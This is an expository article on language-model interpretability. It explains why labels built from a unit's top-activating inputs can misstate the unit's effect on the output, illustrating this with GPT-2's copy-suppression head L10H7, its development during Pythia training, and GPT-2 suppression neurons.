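# Language-model units whose top-activating inputs misdescribe what they do to the output

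## How units are labelled from their inputs, and what the label leaves out

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. With language models, they usually start by giving each part a short label based on what the texts that activate it most have in common. A part that responds to the word "weather" is labelled "weather". This label may describe the texts accurately, but it leaves out how the part changes the model's prediction of the next word, so it can mislead anyone who takes it as an account of what the part does. A "weather" part may well make the word "weather" less likely.

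### From text to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The vector starts as a representation of the token. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it, and by the last layer the vector encodes a prediction of the next token.

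Attention heads and neurons both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then adds a fixed vector, its output direction, multiplied by that number, so it adds nothing when the activation is zero.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change them.

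Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Researchers therefore also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) write the encoder as z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), where x is the model's vector and σ sets most entries of z to zero, and the decoder as x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec, where x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Entry i of z is the activation of feature i. Column i of W_enc determines when the feature is active, and row i of W_dec determines what it contributes to the residual stream. Liu and Deng treat these two roles separately because a person may be able to make sense of only one of them.

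Neurons, attention heads and SAE features can all get labels, and the word "unit" covers all of them.

### The labelling pipeline

The practice of using one language model to label the parts of another goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-4 both to write the labels and to score them. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, where the maximum is 1, and the vast majority scored poorly.

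Later pipelines follow the same basic steps. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran their models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded the activation of every SAE feature. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and marked which tokens the feature was active on and how strongly. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then described what the excerpts had in common. Given phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", it wrote a label about words of movement that often indicate a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way cost about $200.

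Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from a feature's top-activating inputs, the texts on which it is most active, tend to be specific but to miss its weaker activations. Labels written from inputs sampled across the whole range of activation are broader, sometimes too broad to be useful.

Researchers then score the label. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, a model receives the label and a text and predicts the unit's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues added tests that take less compute, in which a judge model only classifies excerpts. In detection, the judge receives the label and a mix of excerpts and picks out those on which the unit is active. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the judge decides whether the unit is active on the marked tokens. A label that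 names the right tokens but the wrong setting can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. All of these tests compare the label with the unit's activations, and none of them uses the next-word probabilities of the model being studied.

Labels of this kind are now widespread. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting model internals, lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors, including by label text. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put the typical SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which researchers inspect perhaps a hundred by hand. They worry that because language models both write and grade the labels, a shared error can go unnoticed.

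Even at predicting when a feature activates, labels may be less accurate for the features that matter more to the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the 100 features whose removal did the most damage to the model with 100 random ones. It used a standard method, in which an explainer model writes each label from up to ten top-activating excerpts plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and a second model then uses the label to detect which excerpts activate the feature. For Qwen-2.5-7B, with Qwen as explainer and random inactive excerpts as the contrast, detection scores ran from 0.52 to 0.72 for the first group and from 0.79 to 0.82 for the random features, where 0.5 is guessing.

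### Why the label cannot settle the effect

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its labels described neurons only as a function of the input text. It gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter or might count sentences. The label "periods" would fit the neuron in either case.

Reversing a neuron's output direction shows what a label based on its inputs leaves out. A neuron that reads the residual stream r has activation a(r) and adds a(r)·d to the stream, where d is its output direction. Within one pass over a text, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so what the neuron adds cannot change r. Replacing d with −d therefore leaves the neuron's activations unchanged on every text in the corpus. Its top-activating inputs are the same, so the explainer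 model gets the same prompt, which gives no basis for a different label, and that label gets the same simulation, detection and fuzzing scores. But the neuron's direct contribution to the logits, a(r) times the unembedding applied to d, changes sign for every token in the vocabulary.

("Direct" means the part that goes straight to the unembedding, with the model's final normalization step held fixed. Later layers may respond to the change in their own ways. And the text has to be fixed: if the model were writing its own text, the reversed neuron would lead to different words and so to different activations.)

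Suppose a unit is active on texts about making coffee, in a model whose whole vocabulary is "sugar", "milk" and "rain". After "She stirred her coffee and added some", the unit's activation is 2. Without the unit, the logits of the three words would be 2, 1 and 0. We can compare three versions of the unit that differ only in output direction. For each point of activation, the promoting version adds 0.5 to the logit of "sugar", leaves "milk" unchanged and subtracts 0.5 from "rain". The suppressing version has the opposite output direction. The neutral version changes none of the three logits, because the unembedding maps its output direction to zero.

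| Version | Activation | Added to logits (sugar, milk, rain) | Final logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting | 2 | +1, 0, −1 | 3, 1, −1 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| Suppressing | 2 | −1, 0, +1 | 1, 1, 1 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| Neutral | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |

An explainer model would label all three versions "making coffee", and a judge model would accept the label each time. Amplifying the unit to get more sugar would work in only one of the three versions.

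The argument needs adjusting for SAE features, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct the model's real activations. A feature with a reversed decoder row would reconstruct them badly, so training would correct it. But that training doesn't determine how later layers use the feature. They could use it to raise the logit for "sugar" or to lower it, and the feature's activations would be the same in both cases.

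*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a related and more general result. It considers any evidence that can be computed from a model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, such as a correlation between a feature and an answer. In general, this evidence determines neither the size nor the sign of an intervention's first-order effect, which is the change expected from a small push. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only along certain directions, and two networks can agree on every one of those prompts while responding in opposite ways to a push in some other direction. The exception is a push that is, on average, a combination of differences already present among the prompts. A labelling pipeline has even less evidence, because it never uses the model's outputs. With access to the weights, one can find the first-order effect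 by computing a gradient through the network.

### Looking at the output side

Researchers have three basic ways to find out what a unit does to the output.

Vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, multiplies a unit's output direction v by the unembedding matrix W_U. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the formula as w = W_U LayerNorm(v). The highest entries of w correspond to the tokens the unit promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The method takes a single matrix multiplication and no input text, but it ignores what later layers do with the unit's contribution and works less well in early layers.

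Steering means setting a unit's activation artificially, usually high, while the model generates text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the model an open-ended prompt such as "I think" and let it generate up to 25 tokens. The strength is hard to choose because steering changes little when it is too weak and ruins the text when it is too strong. Steering can also push a unit's activation well outside its normal range.

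Ablating a unit means setting its activation to zero or to an average value, then running the rest of the model to see what changes. For an SAE feature with activation z and decoder row d, setting the activation to zero subtracts z·d from the residual stream. Unlike vocabulary projection, ablation includes the responses of later layers. A small effect can mean that other units compensated for the missing one.

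An example from Guo and colleagues shows why the sign of a feature's effect needs checking. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers on this type of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. They picked this example after the fact, but their overall results show the same problem. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, while a linear fit to the activations did so in only 17 to 35 percent. Some of the fit's misses may not be reversed signs, because it uses only the last position in the prompt and predicts no change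 for a feature that is active only earlier.

Vocabulary projection agrees reasonably well with ablation when the projection gives a clear answer. Liu and Deng ablated features whose projection pointed to a coherent cluster of tokens and compared them with ablated features that had no such cluster, matched for size and position. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, ablation changed the top token's logit more for the feature with a coherent cluster.

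### Three kinds of mismatch

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL carry the concepts named in their original GPT-4 labels through to the output. Even neurons with the most confident labels had little or no causal effect of this kind, and those labels also had high error rates in describing which inputs activate the neurons.

A unit can promote something other than what activates it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a Gemma-2-2B feature that responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", and they could not establish a connection between the two. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) found a feature on Neuronpedia that the older labelling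 method had called "citation numbers". In its top-activating inputs, the token right after the activation peak was always "8", so "say 8" was a better label. The feature's most promoted tokens were unrelated to the number, so vocabulary projection would not have revealed this role either.

A unit can also suppress the word that its top-activating inputs suggest. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied neurons in Meta's OPT models that are active almost only on one word and its variants. For over 80 percent of them, the output direction pointed away from the word that triggered them. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model is active on "weather"; it promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Another is active on "school", promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school". This suppression makes sense because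 the model has just read the word and has to predict the next one. Voita and colleagues interpret it as a way to remove information about the current token. Their evidence comes from vocabulary projection in early layers, where the method is least dependable, and they did not ablate the neurons. More strangely, some neurons suppress words that the context makes likely.

The labelling pipeline now partly addresses the first problem but hardly addresses the second at all. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* labels still come from top-activating tokens and texts alone. Its *np_max-act-logits* labels add a unit's top ten logits to the explainer's prompt, which Lin describes as the top positive ones. For a "weather" neuron like the one in OPT, the prompt would include "patterns" and "conditions" but would not show that "weather" was at the bottom of the list. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language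 Autoencoders*, skipped the texts and passed feature vectors straight to a model trained to put activations into words. The model produced passable labels for some features, but they do not know why this works, and they warn that such models confabulate.

A unit can also change the output without favouring any particular word. Some features act on attention. Liu and Deng point out that a feature may change what a position attends to in the next layer, or how strongly later positions attend to that position, without corresponding to any recognisable token. By their criteria, only about a quarter of features in two Gemma-2 models project onto a coherent cluster of tokens, though the cutoffs are partly a matter of choice. Other features promote different words in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the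 same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features had one consistent effect. Features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt were among the least consistent, as expected, because the word to copy depends on the prompt. Neither a list of promoted words nor a topic label helps much in describing such a feature.

### What input-based labels get right

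A good input-based label, which is written from a unit's top-activating inputs, describes when the unit is active. For some purposes, this is enough. Someone who wants to know whether a model is processing a legal citation needs a unit that is active on legal citations, regardless of how that unit affects the next word.

A feature's input and output meanings also match or come close fairly often. Liu, Li and colleagues compared them for 215 features with well-supported descriptions on both sides. The meanings differed in 70.7 percent of cases, but most of these were what they call shifts, where the two meanings have an intelligible link, as when a feature for trucks promotes "freight" and "loading". Only 7 percent had no established link. The remaining 29 percent matched, including a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". Gur-Arieh and colleagues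 compared labels from texts with labels from vocabulary projection and judged 41 percent of pairs similar. The line between a shift and a match is a judgment call, and someone who only wants the general topic will find the input-based label adequate more often than the 70.7 percent figure suggests.

A feature's input label matches its effect on the output most closely when the feature responds to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that for 89 percent of such features, the word that activates the feature most is also the top word in its vocabulary projection, against 12 percent for other features. When they ablated single-word features in seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit of the feature's own word fell significantly in 178 of 208 layers. For these features, it is usually right to assume that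 the input label also describes the effect on the output. But single-word features are rare, and they get rarer as models grow. In the same study, they made up 1.48 percent of a layer's features in GPT-2 Small and 0.14 percent in Gemma-2-9B.

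## An attention head in GPT-2 that suppresses copied words

The most thoroughly tested unit that suppresses what its inputs suggest is L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, numbered from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) argues that the head's main role is to suppress copying. When earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the word less likely to come next. This differs from the OPT neurons that Voita and colleagues described, which suppress the word the model has just read.

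### Three steps on one sentence

McDougall and colleagues call the mechanism copy suppression and illustrate it with "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war". The layers before L10H7 predict " love", copied from earlier in the text. (GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word.) From the final token, " and", L10H7 attends back to " love". It then lowers the logit of " love" by adding to the residual stream a vector that points away from that token's unembedding direction.

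Suppose, with invented numbers, that " love" and " war" are the only candidates for the next word, and that their logits are 4 and 3 before the head acts. Softmax gives " love" a probability of 73.1 percent and " war" 26.9 percent. L10H7 then subtracts 2 from the logit of " love", lowering it to 2. The two probabilities swap, and " war" becomes the top prediction even though its own logit is unchanged. The model's loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, " war", falls from 1.31 to 0.31.

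The same thing happens in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages built to resemble GPT-2's training data. After "successfully stopped cocaine and", the copied candidate is "cocaine" and the right word is "alcohol". In a passage about people who chose weak passwords for their Adobe accounts, the copied candidate is "Adobe" and the right word is "passwords".

To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a case as copy suppression if the same earlier word was among the ten most likely predictions in the residual stream that the head reads, one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three conditions. The sample included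 only cases where removing the head increased the loss, so this figure applies only to the predictions that the head improved most.

### What the attention pattern suggests

An attention head's closest equivalent to top-activating inputs is its attention pattern, which shows how strongly each position attends to each earlier one. The rest of this paragraph is reasoning, not the result of an experiment. Someone who looked only at L10H7's pattern would see "and" attending to "love", and many other positions attending to an earlier word that could plausibly come next. Because most attention heads that researchers have studied make the tokens they attend to more likely, the natural label would be something like "copies a fitting word from earlier in the text". L10H7 actually suppresses those words, so amplifying it to make the model repeat itself more would have the opposite effect.

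The argument about reversing a neuron's output direction also applies to heads. Separate weights determine where a head attends and what it writes, so reversing the sign of its output leaves its attention pattern on a fixed text unchanged. In the invented example, a reversed L10H7 would add 2 to the logit of " love" and raise the token's probability to 95.3 percent.

GPT-2 Small contains attention heads with nearly opposite effects on the output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model prefers it to "John" in 99.3 percent of such sentences. To find which heads directly affect this choice, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with the one it makes when the sentence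 contains three unrelated names. This reduced the margin of "Mary" over "John" when done to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and increased it when done to 10.7 (L10H7) or 11.10.

Wang and colleagues named the helpful heads "name movers" and the other two "negative name movers". Both kinds have similar attention patterns, since both attend to names, but their output weights have opposite effects on the logit of the attended name. To test this, they computed the logits each head would produce if it attended fully to a given name, and checked how often that name was in the top five. For name movers, it was in the top five more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For negative name movers, they first reversed the sign of the output, and the name was then in the top five 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

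### The evidence in the weights

An attention head reads from source positions, S, and writes to a destination position, D, with residual-stream vectors x_S and x_D. The head uses its query-key circuit, W_QK, to give each source a score, x_Dᵀ W_QK x_S, and a softmax over the scaled scores produces attention weights A(D,S) that sum to 1. It then uses its output-value circuit, W_OV, to add Σ A(D,S) · W_OV x_S to the residual stream at D. The two circuits are separate enough that Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, could swap one between two heads while leaving the other in place.

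McDougall and colleagues tested each circuit on GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens without running the model on any text. They represented the token at the source position with the output of the model's first neuron layer for that token alone, because later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to rely on that output more than on the original embedding.

For the output-value circuit, multiplying each of these vectors by W_OV and then by the unembedding gives a table in which column i lists what L10H7 would add to every logit if it attended only to token i. The diagonal entry in that column is the head's effect on token i itself. For 84.70 percent of tokens, this entry was among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02 percent expected by chance. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "their". Seeing "of" earlier in a text is no reason to expect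 it again, so there may be little copying of such words to suppress.

The table assumes that the head attends to a single token and that the source position contains information only about that token, which is never quite true in practice. But the result largely held on real text. In OpenWebText, when L10H7 gave a source token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 percent of cases.

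To test the query-key circuit, the researchers set the destination vector to the unembedding direction of token i, representing a model that predicts only token i, and checked which source token scored highest. For 95.72 percent of tokens, it was token i itself.

GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that merely matches similar vectors, and attends to earlier copies of the current word, might also pass this test. Repeating the test with a destination vector that represents token i as the current input, instead of as the prediction, gave a much weaker match. The head's attention follows the prediction, so an account that mentions only the words in the text would not fully describe even when the head is active.

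### Removing everything except copy suppression

The weights show that L10H7 can suppress copied words, but not how much of its effect on ordinary text is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues first established that the head works mostly by changing the logits directly. Replacing its direct contribution with an average raised the model's loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Replacing only its influence through later layers raised the loss by 0.0016.

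They then designed an ablation that removes everything in the head's direct contribution except copy suppression. The head's output at a destination is a sum of vectors, one from each source token. The ablation keeps the vectors from the 5 percent of source tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that destination, judging by vocabulary projection, and replaces the others with averages. From each vector it keeps, it retains only the part along the source token's own unembedding direction, and only if that part is negative. In "All's fair in love and", the ablation keeps the push from " love" against " love", but it would delete any effect the head had of raising " war" or lowering some unrelated word.

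To score the result, they used the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after an intervention, averaged over OpenWebText:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

Here D_CSPA is the divergence after the copy suppression-preserving ablation, and D_MA is the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average. The score would be 0 if keeping copy suppression were no better than removing the head, and 100 percent if the deleted parts made no difference. L10H7 scored 76.9 percent overall and 88.1 percent in the 1 percent of predictions where removing the head mattered most.

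Applying only the restriction on source tokens gave 95.2 percent, and applying only the restriction on what the head writes gave 81.1 percent. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from restricting what the head writes, perhaps partly because L10H7 also suppresses close relatives of the word it attends to. In 42 percent of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90 percent of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended token, differing for instance in its ending, capitalization or preceding space. For example, the head suppressed "prison" when it attended to "prisons", and "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap". The ablation removes this suppression of related words unless the two tokens have similar unembedding directions.

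L10H7's 76.9 percent was the highest score, but many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50 percent when McDougall and colleagues gave them the same treatment, so a score of 50 percent is weak evidence that a head performs copy suppression. L10H7's score rose to 82 percent when they used the average change in loss instead of KL divergence, but fell to 45 percent when they used the absolute size of the change on each prediction. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in words that were already unlikely. L10H7 also makes the right word less likely almost as often as it makes it more likely, even though it helps on average.

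Even so, this is much stronger evidence than input-based labels usually have, because the ablation tests across ordinary text which word the head acts on and whether it promotes or suppresses that word.

### Labels from narrow tasks

The name "negative name mover" correctly describes the effect as negative, but it is too narrow because it came from a single task in which the words to copy were always names. L10H7 lowers both "Mary" and "love" because earlier components have copied the word and it appears in the text, where the head can attend to it. On the task Wang and colleagues studied, this works against the right answer, and they guessed that these heads "hedge", lowering the model's confidence so that its mistakes add less to its loss. Someone who saw only that task could easily conclude, wrongly, that the head is a defect or that it has something to do with indirect objects.

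Separate research had found what McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction heads. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "lamp river" and later "lamp" again, they raise the probability of "river" coming next. Anti-induction heads attend to the same earlier "river" but lower its probability. McDougall and colleagues suspected that this was also copy suppression, with the induction heads supplying the copied prediction. They scored heads from several model families on how much they suppressed copied words in ordinary text and in repeated random sequences. Among heads that did so in both, the two scores correlated strongly, though some heads suppressed copied words in only one.

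Work with sparse autoencoders also supports the broader account. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained them on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention layers. In layer 10 it found features that are activated by earlier occurrences of a token and strongly lower that token's logit. Head L10H7 contributes most to these features. Neuronpedia's newer labelling method would miss this suppression, as it would for the "weather" neuron.

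L10H7 would be hard to use today as a fair test of whether an automated method can discover such an effect, because if the method relies on a language model, a correct label may come from that model's training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run any experiments, it listed individual heads by number with their published roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

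### Self-repair

Copy suppression also makes it harder to measure a unit's importance by ablation, because it contributes to self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a model to compensate for a missing one. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the margin of "Mary" over "John" and L10H7 subtracts 2. Ablating the name movers removes the 3, but it also removes most of the copied prediction that L10H7 was suppressing, so L10H7 might now subtract only 0.5. The margin then falls by 1.5 instead of 3, which makes the name movers look half as important as they are.

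McDougall and colleagues measured this on the indirect-object task. They removed the name movers and recorded how much each later component's contribution to the margin changed. A component's share of the self-repair is its change divided by the sum of the changes over all later components. L10H7 and L11H10, the other negative name mover, together accounted for 39 percent. To check that the name movers were driving these two heads, they replaced the input the heads receive from the name movers with input from an unrelated sentence. The two heads then attended almost equally to both names, with a difference of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

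Other heads, called "backup" heads, instead produce self-repair by raising the name's logit. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are gone. A recovered margin alone therefore doesn't show whether a head started raising the name's logit or stopped lowering it.

L11H10 acts as a backup for L10H7. When L10H7 suppresses a word, the model predicts that word less strongly, so L11H10 has less to suppress. Removing L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more. Ablating one head at a time can therefore understate the effect of both, and so can labels based on such ablations.

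### What the account leaves out

McDougall and colleagues explain L10H7's effect on a word better than they predict when the head will act. The test of the query-key circuit used a destination vector that contained only a predicted word, while the real residual stream contains much more. When they recalculated the head's attention on ordinary text, using only the part of the residual stream along each earlier token's unembedding direction, they recovered 25 percent of the head's effect as measured by KL divergence. Including related word forms and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token raised this to 61 percent. A large discrepancy remained in 57 of 6,000 predictions, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalized word. They think the most likely explanation is that their method missed some cases of copy suppression, not that the head was doing something else.

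The same gap appears in the indirect-object task, where the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the unembedding direction of "Mary" mattered slightly more for L10H7's attention than the part along that direction. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents. This doesn't affect the 76.9 percent result, because that ablation leaves the head's attention weights unchanged and only filters which source tokens count.

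Copy suppression is also less clear-cut in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in several model families, including a Pythia model with about 6 billion parameters. In Llama-2 7B and 13B, the strongest candidates had much smaller direct effects on the logits, possibly because suppression is spread over more heads. The Llama models' heads did not divide into positive and negative ones on the indirect-object task, so a larger model may not have a head whose role is as clear as L10H7's.

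### How copying and suppression develop during training

Nobody knows for certain why models form such heads, but McDougall and colleagues offer several possibilities. The heads might reduce overconfidence, since L10H7 makes GPT-2's predictions more spread out while most heads do the opposite. Alternatively, they might correct earlier heads that copy too readily. To test the second idea, the researchers suggested checking whether suppression appears together with copying in models saved partway through training.

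In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, on the same task of choosing between a name mentioned once and a name mentioned twice. Early in training, the models do worse than chance. The 160-million-parameter model reaches its lowest point at step 2,000, where it prefers the right name in only 31.7 percent of sentences. Its general ability to predict text keeps improving throughout this period, with the loss falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine further training runs, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all showed the same dip.

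(At its lowest point the model rarely produces either name. In nearly 99 percent of sentences its top prediction is some other word. The dip is in its preference between the two names.)

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin used one set of sentences to pick out heads that seemed to favour the repeated name. On different sentences, they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. This shifted the logit difference between the right name and the repeated name in favour of the right name at every model size, by 0.804 in the 160-million-parameter model. They also changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention, and the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name. This is good evidence that the heads copy the name, since there would be no reason for their contribution to follow the substitution if they raised the repeated name in some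 other way.

They then found the head in the final model whose removal most damaged the correct preference, and traced it back through training. At the end of training, this head attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. At the lowest point, it does almost none of this.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Suppressing head | Attention to the repeated name, lowest point → end | Direct effect on that name's logit, lowest point → end | Gap closed by transplant |
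|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 31.7% | L8H9 | 0.0088 → 0.934 | −0.034 → −6.22 | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 29.3% | L12H12 | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.005 → −2.10 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 36.3% | L11H0 | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.025 → −7.27 | 40.5% |

For the last column, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's weights from the end of training into the same head at the lowest point, leaving the rest of the early model unchanged. In the 160-million-parameter model, this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849, compared with +3.790 at the end of training, and raised accuracy to 68.7 percent. The weights this head learns later are therefore enough to reverse the early preference in many sentences, but other parts of the model also contribute to the full recovery.

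The Pythia heads resemble L10H7 in that they attend to a name and lower its logit. On this task, however, L10H7 hurts performance by lowering the right name, while the Pythia heads help by lowering the wrong one. Attending to a name and lowering its logit is also only part of copy suppression. In the full mechanism, an earlier prediction of the name drives the attention. A label such as "suppresses the repeated name" fits L8H9 only from a certain point in training. A thousand steps after the lowest point, its attention to the name had reached 0.849, but its direct effect on the logit was still only −1.338.

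Copying develops before suppression, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained independently. At step 1,500, replacing the output of the head that would later become the main suppressor barely changed the logit difference. At the end of training, the same replacement reduced it by 1.928 in one model and 1.506 in the other. They do not claim to have explained the order. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may favour learning copying first. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

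Correction of an earlier head can't fully explain copy suppression in every model. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy suppression in small models trained to sort lists. In these models, the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and receives none of its output, so it cannot be responding to that head's mistakes. It seems instead to make small adjustments to what the copying head contributes.

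## Neurons that lower the words expected next

L10H7 can lower almost any word, because it lowers whichever word it attends to. A neuron's output direction is fixed, so it directly raises and lowers the same tokens in every text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many neurons in GPT-2 that lower one coherent set of tokens, such as years, and leave the rest of the vocabulary nearly unchanged. They called these suppression neurons. The neurons are most often active just before a word from the set they lower, so someone reading their top-activating inputs would identify the right words but wrongly infer that the neurons raise them.

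Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that lower the words expected next while looking for neurons that recur from one model to the next. They compared activations on 100 million tokens across five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from different random starting weights. In one copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in the others. To interpret these, the researchers wrote several hundred automated tests to check whether a property of a token, such as containing a digit, explained when a neuron was active. They then tested the neurons' effects on the output in a similar way. In the later layers, almost all the recurring neurons raised the probability of a particular set of tokens, lowered the probability of such a set, or raised it for one part of the vocabulary and lowered it for the rest.

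### A neuron's effect on every token

The calculation is vocabulary projection, except that Gurnee and colleagues kept the number for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, where most uses of the method keep only the top and bottom of the list:

effects = W_U · w_out

Here w_out is the neuron's output direction and W_U is the unembedding, which holds one vector per token. The neuron's effect on a token's logit, per unit of activation, is the dot product of that token's vector with w_out. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and w_out were (1, −2). If the vector for "1970" were (−1, 1), the effect would be −1 − 2 = −3. If the vector for "banana" were (2, 1), it would be 2 − 2 = 0. At an activation of 0.5, the neuron would subtract 1.5 from the logit of "1970" and not change the logit of "banana".

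The researchers first subtracted the average token vector from each token's vector, which removes any shift that all the logits share. They also based their statistics on cosine similarities, which ignore vector length. The results therefore describe the shape of a neuron's effect, not its strength.

### Kurtosis, skew and variance

Each of the 98,304 neurons has an effect on each of 50,257 tokens. That is too many numbers to read, but three summary statistics are enough to sort many of the neurons. If e is the effect on a token, μ is the average effect and s is the standard deviation, then z = (e − μ)/s measures how far the token's effect lies from the average, in standard deviations. Skew is the average of z³ over the vocabulary, and kurtosis is the average of z⁴.

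Raising z to the fourth power makes the few most extreme tokens count for far more than the rest, so kurtosis is high when a neuron affects a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all. The fourth power also discards the sign. The cube keeps it, so skew is positive when the extreme tokens are ones the neuron raises and negative when they are ones it lowers. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. (Some researchers subtract 3, so that a bell curve scores 0.)

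If a neuron adds 1 to the logit of one word in a ten-word vocabulary and nothing to the other nine, its average effect is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The raised word has a z-score of 3, and each of the others has a z-score of −1/3. The raised word contributes 81 to the sum of fourth powers and the other nine add about 0.1 in total. Dividing the sum by ten gives a kurtosis of 8.1. The table compares this neuron with three others.

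| Effects on the ten words | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on one word, 0 on nine | 0.09 | +2.67 | 8.1 | Prediction |
| −1 on one word, 0 on nine | 0.09 | −2.67 | 8.1 | Suppression |
| +1 on five words, −1 on five | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | Partition |
| +1 on one word, −1 on another, 0 on eight | 0.20 | 0 | 5.0 | Mixed |

The first three types come from Gurnee and colleagues. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew, and suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew. Partition neurons change the logits of most tokens, so their variance distinguishes them. One partition neuron they found raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of tokens that don't, which favours starting a new word over continuing the current one.

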